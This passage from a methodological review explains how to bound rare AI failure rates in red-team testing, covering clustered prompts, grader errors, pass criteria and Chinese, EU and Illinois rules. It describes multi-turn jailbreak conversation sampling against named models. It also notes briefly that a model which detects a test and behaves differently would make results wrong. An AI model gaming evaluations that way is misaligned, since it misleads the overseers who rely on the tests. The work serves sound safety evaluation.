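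This result is less absolute than Kaur's term "impossibility result" suggests. The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and with a million trials the boundary moves to about 1 in 720,000. A stricter threshold moves it the other way, to about 1 in 22,000 at $\tau=0.1$ and 100,000 trials. The choice of acceptable rate matters less. Even if an acceptable system never failed, the tester would need half as many trials as when the acceptable rate is half the unsafe one. The analysis also concerns fixed lists of prompts, whereas Kaur treats an adaptive campaign as a single trial.

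### One failure against a clean run

People tend to assume that one failure is always more informative than any number of passes. Kaur shows that this is wrong for common failures. If exactly one of the $n$ trials fails, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table gives the results of both formulas for 520 trials, again assuming an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, and a prior probability of 50% that the system is unsafe.

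| Unsafe rate | Belief after no failures | Belief after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

In the top row, a single failure is evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unsafe system would have produced about five failures and an acceptable one between two and three. The same is true for unsafe rates above about 0.27%. Below that, one failure is evidence that the system is unsafe, and below about 0.13% it shifts the odds more than a run with no failures does. As failures become rarer still, a run with no failures provides almost no evidence, while one failure nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe.

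These results are about how often a system fails, not whether it can *ever* do something, such as produce a working recipe for a nerve agent. One reproduced example is enough to show that a model can do this, unless the grader made a mistake, while a clean run is almost no evidence that it can't. Kaur separates the two questions and warns that comparing the evidence from a proof of capability with the evidence from a clean run would exaggerate the importance of a single failure.

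### Comparing two systems takes more trials

Developers often claim that a new model fails less often than the old one. Such a claim needs far more data than a limit on one model's rate. Suppose that the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%. The sample-size formula from matched-prompt testing applies here too, with 1.645 in place of 1.96 if the tester only wants to detect an improvement:

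$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2\,[0.01\times0.99+0.005\times0.995]}{(0.01-0.005)^2}\approx 3{,}700$$

Kaur calculates from less rounded values that the test needs 3,679 prompts per system, or 4,670 if it is two-sided. In Kaur's simulations, a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts detected this improvement only 22.6% of the time. None of the eight test sets in the study, the largest of which had 2,100 questions, detected it at least 80% of the time.

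For a single system, 299 trials without a failure are enough to put the upper bound just below 1%. But a system with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. To give it an 80% chance of a bound below 1%, the tester needs about 1,900 trials and has to allow for up to 12 failures. This is still only about a quarter of the 7,400 trials that the comparison takes across both systems, because there the tester has to estimate two uncertain rates instead of checking one against a fixed limit.

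Small failure counts are weak evidence for ranking models. One model might have no failures in 520 trials while another has three. If the two have the same failure rate, any three failures will all fall on the second model about one time in eight. The second model would need at least five failures, against none for the first, for this chance to be below 5%. If neither model fails in 520 trials, the upper bound on each failure rate is 0.57%, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

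### The precedent from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. The usual requirement for life-critical systems was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software as a black box, by running it and checking its outputs. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

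The NASA researchers also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program with published failure data, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than expected under independence. Showing that versions fail independently at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the combined system directly. An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the share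 of harmful outputs its filter misses also assumes independence, but a prompt that makes the model produce harmful output may well be more likely than average to make the filter miss it.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. A tester who begins with no useful prior knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Similarly, with a uniform prior, 520 clean trials give a chance of almost exactly 50% that the next 520 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini show that a tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before testing that the program will reach a million. They judged that a good development process, experience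 with similar products and mathematical proofs each help to justify such a belief, but that even in combination these fell well short of the most demanding requirements.

Littlewood and Strigini's earlier work showed only how much failure-free operation each claim requires, and left readers to decide whether that much testing was practical. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that others had credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish, of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They added that faster computers had since made much longer tests possible, so the limiting factor was increasingly whether a test could reliably detect a failure.

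It is much easier to run many trials on a language model than on flight-control software, because a response takes seconds and many copies of the model can run at once. A developer may be able to run a million trials, which would give an upper bound of three in a million if no failures occurred. Having expert human graders judge a million responses would be much harder.

### Certified bounds on conversations

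Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, applied the Clopper-Pearson method to conversations in which a user approaches a harmful goal indirectly. They took 28 scenarios about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. For each scenario, they used three language models to write related but less obviously dangerous questions, and kept 100 of them. They then linked questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates, forming a network that a simulated user could move through.

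A conversation is a random sequence of questions from this network, and one whole conversation is one trial. The researchers drew the sequences in four ways:

- choosing questions at random, and adding jailbreak text to some of them
- following links, so that each question relates to the one before
- following links to a final question close to the harmful request
- adapting the choice of questions to the model's refusals

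They sampled 50 conversations for each scenario and method, had GPT-4o decide whether any response was catastrophic, and calculated a two-sided 95% interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across the cybercrime scenarios for three of the six models, all released in 2025.

| Model | Random, with jailbreak text | Linked questions | Linked, harmful ending | Adapted to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
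| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0.1% to 10.6% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 12.3% to 37.1% | 19.5% to 46.7% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 47.2% to 75.3% | 54.3% to 81.3% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The lower limits in these results are much more informative than the upper limits. In a typical cybercrime scenario, at least 72% of random conversations with jailbreak text led DeepSeek-R1 to a response that GPT-4o classified as catastrophic, a rate too high for sampling error to plausibly explain. With 50 conversations, even a model that never fails gets an interval of 0% to 7.1%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure per scenario, or about 250,000 for all 68 scenarios under just one of the four methods.

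Each interval covers only conversations drawn by the stated method from the 100 questions for one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4's interval is 2.8% to 20.5% under one method but 19.5% to 46.7% under two others. None of the intervals estimates how often real users get catastrophic help, since nobody knows how often their conversations resemble the sampled ones. Like the bias certificates, the intervals don't limit what a determined attacker could achieve. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, the researchers' plain-language account of the work, criticises existing benchmarks for lacking "confidence bounds on worst-case conversational risks", but an upper limit of 7.1% on the average over random conversations does not bound the worst case either, because a single sequence of questions could succeed every time and barely affect the average.

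## Dependent prompts, unrepresentative samples and grading errors

If a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate, but few adversarial tests meet all the assumptions behind this bound. Prompts written from one template tend to fail together, which makes the bound too low. If the test prompts differ from real traffic, the bound can be wrong in either direction. It is also too low if graders miss failures, and too high if they flag acceptable outputs.

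### Prompts that fail together

As Kaur points out, benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. A tester might write 120 scenarios with blanks for details such as the speaker's job, then fill in each one 25 ways to get 3,000 prompts. If the model is weak on one scenario, it may fail several of that scenario's 25 prompts. If it passes the first 24, it will probably pass the last one too, so the last result adds little information.

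The *intra-cluster correlation* $\rho$ measures how strongly results from the same template agree. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all prompts from a template always give the same result. When failures are rare, $\rho$ is close to the chance that one prompt fails, given that another from the same template has failed. With $m$ prompts per template, the variance of the observed failure share grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

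$$D = 1+(m-1)\rho$$

For 25 prompts per template and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing 3,000 by 3.4 gives an *effective sample size* of about 882, so the failure share is as uncertain as it would be with 882 independent prompts. A common shortcut is to put this number into the formula for a clean run, which gives an upper bound of 0.34%.

Kaur advises against the shortcut, because the Clopper-Pearson method needs a whole number of independent trials and 882 is only a statement about variance. The alternative is a *beta-binomial model*, in which each template has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution. If the average failure rate is $r$, the distribution has parameters $a=r(1-\rho)/\rho$ and $b=(1-r)(1-\rho)/\rho$. The chance that all 120 templates come out clean is then

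$$\left[\prod_{j=0}^{24}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}\right]^{120}$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives the upper bound.

| Assumption about the 3,000 clean prompts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial, $\rho=0.1$ | 0.20% |
| Effective sample size of 882 | 0.34% |
| All 25 prompts from a template always agree ($\rho=1$) | 2.5% |

The beta-binomial bound and the shortcut differ because the chance of seeing no failures depends on how many templates fail, while the variance also depends on how many failures each one produces. In this model, a template with any failures has about two on average. The 3,000 prompts are therefore about as likely to show no failures as 1,500 independent ones, which gives the bound of 0.20%. Templates with many failures disproportionately increase the variance, so the design effect is 3.4 instead of two. The design effect is therefore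 the right correction for the margin of error around an observed failure share, but it is too severe for a run with no failures.

The bound depends on how failures are spread across templates as well as on the correlation. If a tenth of failures come from templates that always fail and the rest are spread evenly, the correlation is still about 0.1 but the bound is only 0.11%. If most templates never fail and the others fail on about one prompt in ten, the correlation is also about 0.1 but the bound is 0.27%. These are roughly the lowest and highest bounds for a correlation of 0.1, as long as each template has its own failure probability and its prompts fail independently given that probability.

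The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a run with no failures, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster. The value has to come from another test, perhaps of an earlier model that failed more often on the same templates, and it may not apply to the current model. Reducing the dependence when designing the test is safer. If the tester spreads the 3,000 prompts over 600 templates, with five prompts each, the beta-binomial bound falls from 0.20% to 0.12% at the same correlation.

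Repeated responses to one prompt also form a cluster, often a tightly correlated one, because for many prompts every response gets the same verdict, as in Larsen's experiment. Prompts and responses are easy to confuse, as the results in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 show. Four of the 328 prompts produced harmful responses, and the model answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses. Dividing four by 1,640 gives 0.24%, but this is the share of harmful responses only if each of the four prompts produced exactly one. According to Kaur's account of the card, the model failed in about half of its responses to one of them. If that means two or three out of five, the total is between 5 and 18 harmful responses, or 0.30% to 1.1%.

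If all 1,640 responses had been harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful responses would have been 0.18% assuming the responses were independent, and 0.91% assuming responses to the same prompt always agreed. Readers can work out where the appropriate bound probably lies between these two values if the developer reports the numbers of failing prompts, failing responses and responses per prompt. Kaur found no such information about dependence in any of the nine public documents in the review.

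When a test produces failures, a *mixed model* can estimate the clustering and the failure rate together. It is a regression that gives each prompt or template its own random shift. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, includes a random shift for each prompt because the same prompts recur across several runs and settings. With no failures, the standard fit doesn't work, because a failure rate of zero fits the data best for every prompt.

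### Test prompts and real users

Suppose a tester sends each of AdvBench's 520 prompts 100 times and sees no failures in 52,000 responses. For those 520 prompts, the average failure rate is below 0.006% at 95% confidence. For other prompts of the same kind, the upper bound is still 0.57%, because testing 520 prompts can't rule out that one similar prompt in 174 fails every time. Collecting more responses to the same prompts would lower the first bound but not the second.

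Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a report published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the questions that could have been on such a list. The researchers analysed results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

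The usual margin of error comes from dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST calls the resulting interval valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the only randomness is in the model's responses. Mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and problems about logical validity, but on the table problems their scores varied more between problems and less across repeated attempts at the same problem. A tester who found this pattern in a safety test would learn more from new prompts than from repeating the old ones.

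Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and users may ask very different ones. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used word frequencies, and the other used a neural network's representation of meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' queries.

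This isn't surprising, since AdvBench and HarmBench are lists of harmful requests and most people ask chatbots for help with ordinary tasks. The lists were designed to match real attacks, and the comparison doesn't show that they do this poorly. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

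However similarity between prompts is measured, a test can miss failures on the kinds of prompts it leaves out. A model that fails only on requests in Welsh will pass a test with no Welsh prompts, however long the test is, and then fail constantly for a user who writes in Welsh. To apply test results to real use, the tester needs a *linking assumption*, a claim about how the population of test prompts relates to the population of user prompts. For example, if no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common among users as in the test population, the failure rate among users is at most ten times the rate in the test population. A bound of 0.1% on the test rate then becomes a bound of 1% for users. No such factor exists in the Welsh example, because requests in Welsh never appear in the test.

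If the tester knows how common each kind of request is, weighting by *stratum* (a category of requests) corrects for a test with different proportions. The tester measures the failure rate $r_h$ in each stratum $h$ and multiplies it by that stratum's share of traffic, $w_h$:

$$r=\sum_h w_h r_h$$

Suppose that the developer of the painkiller assistant divides the log into three kinds of question and tests 1,000 of each.

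| Question about | Share of log | Failures in 1,000 trials | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doses | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Children's doses | 9% | 2 | 0.018% |
| Combining medicines | 1% | 20 | 0.020% |

The raw failure share is 22 in 3,000, or 0.73%, but the weighted estimate is 0.038%. Bounding each stratum at 98.3% confidence, so that the three bounds hold together at 95%, gives a much higher overall upper bound of about 0.47%. Nearly four-fifths of this bound comes from questions about adult doses, which make up 90% of the traffic but had only 1,000 trials, with no failures. Drawing all 3,000 questions at random from the log would probably have produced about one failure and a bound near 0.16%, but it would have revealed little about the dangerous questions on combining medicines. The better design depends on whether the developer wants to bound the overall rate or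 find the weak spots.

Weighting requires representative trials within each stratum and accurate estimates of each stratum's share of traffic. A log of past traffic may give a good estimate of the share of dosing questions, but the share of attacks can change quickly after someone publishes a new jailbreak. If a model detects a test and behaves differently, even a perfectly representative sample of prompts can give the wrong failure rate for real use.

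### Why a good grader isn't good enough

Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers usually have another language model do the grading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The paper reports that labelling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as human review alone.

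A grader's *sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of true failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of 10,000 outputs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Outputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Acceptable outputs | 9,990 | about 100 | about 9,890 |
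| Total | 10,000 | about 109 | about 9,891 |

The grader judges 99% of the outputs correctly, yet only about 8% of its flags are true failures. It flags 1.09% of outputs, almost eleven times the true failure rate. When failures are rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed failures do. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true failure rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. They therefore write their grader's instructions primarily to avoid false positives, and distrust a sudden rise in the measured rate until someone has checked it.

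If the tester knows $s$ and $f$, a simple correction recovers the failure rate. The flagged share $g$ is the sum of the failures that the grader catches and the acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake:

$$g=s\,r+f(1-r)$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{g-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 article on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses this form for the failure rate of a language model. Here it gives $(1.09-1)/(90-1)$, or 0.1%, which is the true failure rate.

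However, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate has a large effect on the result. The table changes only the tester's estimate of $f$, with the 109 flags and 90% sensitivity held fixed.

| Estimated false-positive rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.33% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |
| 1.2% | −0.12% |

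Estimating $f$ requires a *calibration set* of outputs that both humans and the grader have labelled. With 1,000 acceptable outputs in the set, the margin of error on a false-positive rate of 1% is about 0.6 percentage points, wider than the whole range in the table. Reducing it to 0.05 points would take about 150,000 human labels. Having humans label the test's 10,000 outputs would take far less work.

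### Intervals that allow for grader errors

Many published evaluations ignore grader errors altogether. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in the calibration. Rewritten for failures, with $m_0$ acceptable outputs and $m_1$ failures in the calibration set, its standard error is approximately

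$$\frac{1}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{n}+\frac{(1-r)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\frac{r^2s(1-s)}{m_1}}$$

In the example, with $m_0=1{,}000$ and $m_1=100$, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 0.8%. About 90% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in the false-positive rate. The last term, for sensitivity, contributes less than 0.01%. A tester with a limited number of human labels should therefore use nearly all of them on acceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues propose a version of this that labels a small pilot set first, then divides the remaining labels to make the interval as short as possible.

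*Prediction-powered inference* starts with the grader's flagged share in the full test and subtracts the average amount by which the grader over-reports failures in the calibration set, so $s$ and $f$ don't have to be estimated separately. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A tuned version, which gives the grader less weight when its labels are less informative, reduces the variance further.

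The advantage doesn't help much with rare failures. Suppose humans label 1,000 random outputs and the grader labels another 10,000, with the same error rates as before. By the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues, the untuned method's estimate is about three times as uncertain as one from the 1,000 human labels alone. The tuned version gives the grader very little weight, and the grader's 10,000 labels add about as much precision as 70 more human labels would, because so few of its flags are real.

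In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) examine when a model grader can help certify that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their test converts this limit into a limit on the share of outputs the grader flags, then lowers it to allow for sampling error and uncertainty in the grader's calibration. They show that this test outperforms one based on the human labels alone only if the grader is good enough, and that not knowing the grader's exact error rates greatly reduces the test's power. One of their main illustrations uses a limit of 25%, where false positives matter much less than they do when failures are rare.

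With a limit of 0.1% and the grader from the example, their formula requires fewer than about 55 flags in 10,000 outputs. A grader with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 100 outputs from a system that never fails. So although the test protects the public from unsafe systems, as intended, even a perfect system would almost certainly not get a certificate.

Estimated error rates of exactly 0% or 100% need care because they are still uncertain. If a grader catches all 20 known failures in a calibration set, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty with a Bayesian calculation that draws the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate from their own distributions 200,000 times. Its correction reduced a difference between two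 conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, which was still 3.8 points below the 7.0 found by the study's main rater, itself a language model.

A single interval can also account for both grader errors and dependent trials. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis resampled whole papers to preserve the dependence between comments, redrew the grader's error rates based on a calibration set of 164 pairs, and corrected for those errors. A red team could do the same by resampling templates instead of papers, but only if some outputs fail, because resampling a test with no failures never produces one.

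### Reusing a calibration

Calibrating a grader once and applying the result to every model saves work but can give wrong comparisons, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by $s-f$, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, the same grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one of the benchmark comparisons, sharing a calibration between the two models made the worse one look better, with an interval that excluded the true value.

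Fiedler recommends checking that $s-f$ is large and similar across the models. For rare failures, this isn't enough. The grader in the example has an $s-f$ of 0.89, which looks excellent, but the correction is still nearly useless. Small differences in the grader's error rates between models also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose two models both fail 0.1% of the time, but the grader's false-positive rate is 1% on the first and 1.2% on the second, perhaps because the second gives longer explanations when it refuses. If the grader is calibrated on the first model and the same correction is applied to both, the second appears to fail about 0.3% of the time, more than three times as often as the first. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate would be almost impossible to notice in an ordinary calibration set.

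Dobi and colleagues point out that, even within a single system, a calibration set of examples chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates if the grader makes more mistakes on risky content. They therefore draw their validation examples by the same random procedure as the main sample. A red team would do the equivalent by calibrating its grader on outputs that the same attacks produced from the model under test.

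### When the grader flags nothing

If there are no flags at all, false positives can't have inflated the count, but the grader may have missed failures. Each output has a probability of at least $s\,r$ of getting a flag, so the chance of no flags in $n$ independent outputs is at most $(1-s\,r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of approximately

$$r\le\frac{3}{n\,s}$$

For 3,000 outputs, the bound is 0.11% if the grader catches 90% of failures, 0.20% if it catches half and 0.50% if it catches a fifth. The sensitivity is an estimate, so a careful tester uses its lower confidence limit. If the grader caught all 20 known failures, and the tester uses 97.5% confidence for both the sensitivity and the failure rate to keep 95% overall, the bound is 0.15%. The known failures also have to be as hard to spot as the ones the grader might miss in the test, because a grader that catches 20 blatant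 failures may still overlook dangerous advice in a long technical answer.

The correction formula doesn't work here, because with no flags and a false-positive rate of zero, it gives a failure rate of zero whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case where that estimate would have been badly wrong. An ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore had an automated check for failed conversations. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them, including problems with orders and their confirmation.

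The grading model wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for errors in the order or its confirmation, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about such errors under brand tone. The scores did not affect the final check, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The check's sensitivity to these errors was effectively zero, and with $s=0$ the upper bound on the failure rate is infinite, however many conversations are tested.

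Zhang and colleagues found the fault by having people read the transcripts. Testers can catch some faults of this kind sooner by running a few known failures through the whole grading process and checking that each is counted at the end. Having no false positives can also be a warning sign. A grader that usually flags 1% of acceptable outputs should flag about 30 in 3,000, so if it flags none, it has probably stopped working or is grading something very different from its calibration set.

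### Reviewing flags by hand

When failures are rare, the best use of human graders is usually to review every flagged output. In the example with 10,000 outputs, this means reading 109 responses. If the reviewers confirm nine as failures, the tester can discard the false positives instead of estimating their rate. With a sensitivity of 90%, the estimated failure rate is $9/(10{,}000\times0.9)$, or 0.1%, and the one-sided upper bound is about 0.17%. The statistical correction gave a higher one-sided bound, about 0.7%, even with 1,000 human labels for acceptable outputs.

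Human review also changes what makes a good grader. If nobody checks the flags, the tester needs a grader with very few false positives, like Pinterest's. If humans check every flag, extra false positives only add reading time, so it makes sense to have the grader flag anything doubtful and miss fewer failures.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Dobi and colleagues validate their grader against the majority verdict of three people. A reviewer who wrongly marks one in 1,000 acceptable responses as a failure would add about ten false failures when reading all 10,000 outputs, doubling the apparent failure rate. The same reviewer would probably add none when reading only the 109 flagged outputs, unless people tend to misjudge the same responses as the grader.

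The unflagged outputs still need checking, because the sensitivity of 90% may be wrong. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,891 unflagged outputs and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among them is 0.3%, or about 30 missed failures. With nine confirmed failures and 30 missed ones, the sensitivity would be only 23%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal that a grader misses most failures, but it can't confirm that the grader catches 90% of them. The tester can avoid assuming a sensitivity by adding a bound for the flagged failures to one for the missed failures, each at 97.5% confidence. The resulting upper bound on the overall failure rate is about 0.54%, three times the bound calculated by assuming 90% sensitivity.

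## Setting a pass criterion and knowing what a pass shows

An upper confidence bound shows which failure rates the data rule out, but someone still has to decide whether the system is good enough to release. A *pass criterion* is a rule, fixed before the test, for deciding from the result whether the system passes. The simplest kind is a *sampling plan*, under which the system passes if at most $c$ of $n$ trials fail. Factories have long used such plans to accept or reject batches of goods.

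If the trials are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of passing is the sum from the Clopper-Pearson method, with $c$ in place of $k$:

$$P(\text{pass}\mid p)=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The plan's *operating curve* plots this chance against $p$. A tester can draw it before running any trials, and it gives the risk of passing a system that fails too often and the risk of rejecting one that is acceptable.

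### Choosing how many failures to allow

Passing any of the three plans in the table rules out a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence, because a system with that rate passes each plan at most 5% of the time.

| True failure rate | 299 trials, no failures | 473 trials, at most 1 | 628 trials, at most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
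| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

The plan with no allowed failures needs the fewest tests, but it fails many good systems. It is no stricter than the others at a true failure rate of 1%, even though it sounds stricter. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, fails the first plan about 26% of the time and the last about 3%. A developer whose good system fails by chance will be tempted to run the test again, which creates further problems.

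The tester can choose a plan by setting two failure rates, a higher one at which a system should almost always fail the test and a lower one at which it should almost always pass. If these are 1% and 0.1%, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of error at each, the smallest suitable plan is 628 trials with at most two failures allowed. The closer the two rates are, the more trials the plan needs.

Kaur calls the chance that an unsafe system completes a test without a failure *false certification*. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is 59% for the 520 prompts of AdvBench and 73% for the 313 of StrongREJECT, another public set of harmful requests.

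Even if the system passes with two failures, the developer should investigate both. A plan that allows failures makes sense only if the question is how often the system fails. If a single failure would be unacceptable, one confirmed example should block the release whatever the plan allows.

The tester also has to keep to the plan. Suppose a tester runs 299 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 473 trials, where one failure is allowed. After a second failure, the tester extends it again to 628. Each plan alone has a 5% error rate, but a system with a true failure rate of 1% now has three chances to pass, and it passes 9.3% of the time.

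### China's standard for generative AI

Few public documents contain a numerical pass criterion for generative AI, but the Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), includes one. The standard took effect in November 2025 and supports the registration and evaluation of AI services that can shape public opinion. Georgetown University's research centre CSET has translated it into English.

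The standard lists 31 types of risk. Seventeen concern discrimination or prohibited content, including political content, and the rest include commercial violations, breaches of privacy and unreliable advice. At least 90% of the model's outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines an output as what the model produces before any further processing, so the criterion applies to the model without its output filters.

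An appendix describes how to check this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 types and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand. They also use software to check at least 1,000 questions, and both pass rates must be at least 90%. Two smaller tests measure refusals, each with at least 300 questions from a bank of 500 or more. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

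With 1,000 questions, the main test is a sampling plan that allows up to 100 failures. The table gives the chance of passing one of the two checks, assuming independent questions and correct grading.

| True failure rate on such questions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | Almost 100% |
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test distinguishes well between a model that fails on 8% of the questions and one that fails on 12%. If a model passes with exactly 100 failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 11.7%. The refusal test distinguishes similarly well between failure rates near its own limit. A model that wrongly answers 3% of the questions it should refuse passes 98% of the time, and one that wrongly answers 8% passes 3% of the time.

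Neither test can show that a failure is rare, since models with failure rates of 1% and one in a million are both practically certain to pass. The provider could publish the count as well as the verdict, but even a perfect score on all 2,000 questions in a minimum-sized bank would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate.

The standard also applies its 90% threshold to all the risk types together. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 are about promoting terrorism, a sample of 1,000 contains about 25 of them. A model that gave an unacceptable answer to every question on three types of this size would have about 75 failures and almost certainly pass the main test. It would probably fail the refusal test, because the 17 types make up a larger share of that bank. But the refusal bank need not cover the other 14 types, which include disclosing trade secrets and infringing privacy. A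 model that failed every question on five of these could have as few as 50 failures in the main test and pass every test.

The standard still has some use. Its questions are about risky subjects, so a model that fails on 10% of them could fail much less often on ordinary requests, and the standard separately requires providers to monitor what users type. A model that passes has met a minimum level of safety on the provider's own questions, but a claim about rare failures needs a different test.

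### European and Illinois law

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps providers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to what the Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. For each major risk, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and explains how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but can do so with a word such as "moderate". The measures on estimating and accepting risk set no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate.

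They do require a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including the possibility that a test failed to bring out what the model can do. A provider that uses failure rates could meet part of this requirement by comparing its limit with the upper confidence bound rather than the observed failure rate. Zero failures in 100 trials would then not meet a limit of 1%, because the upper bound is 3%.

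Illinois has gone further on enforcement, but its law sets no limit on test failures. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The numerical thresholds in the text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, define which developers it covers and what counts as a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and pay for an annual independent audit of whether they comply with the law's requirements.

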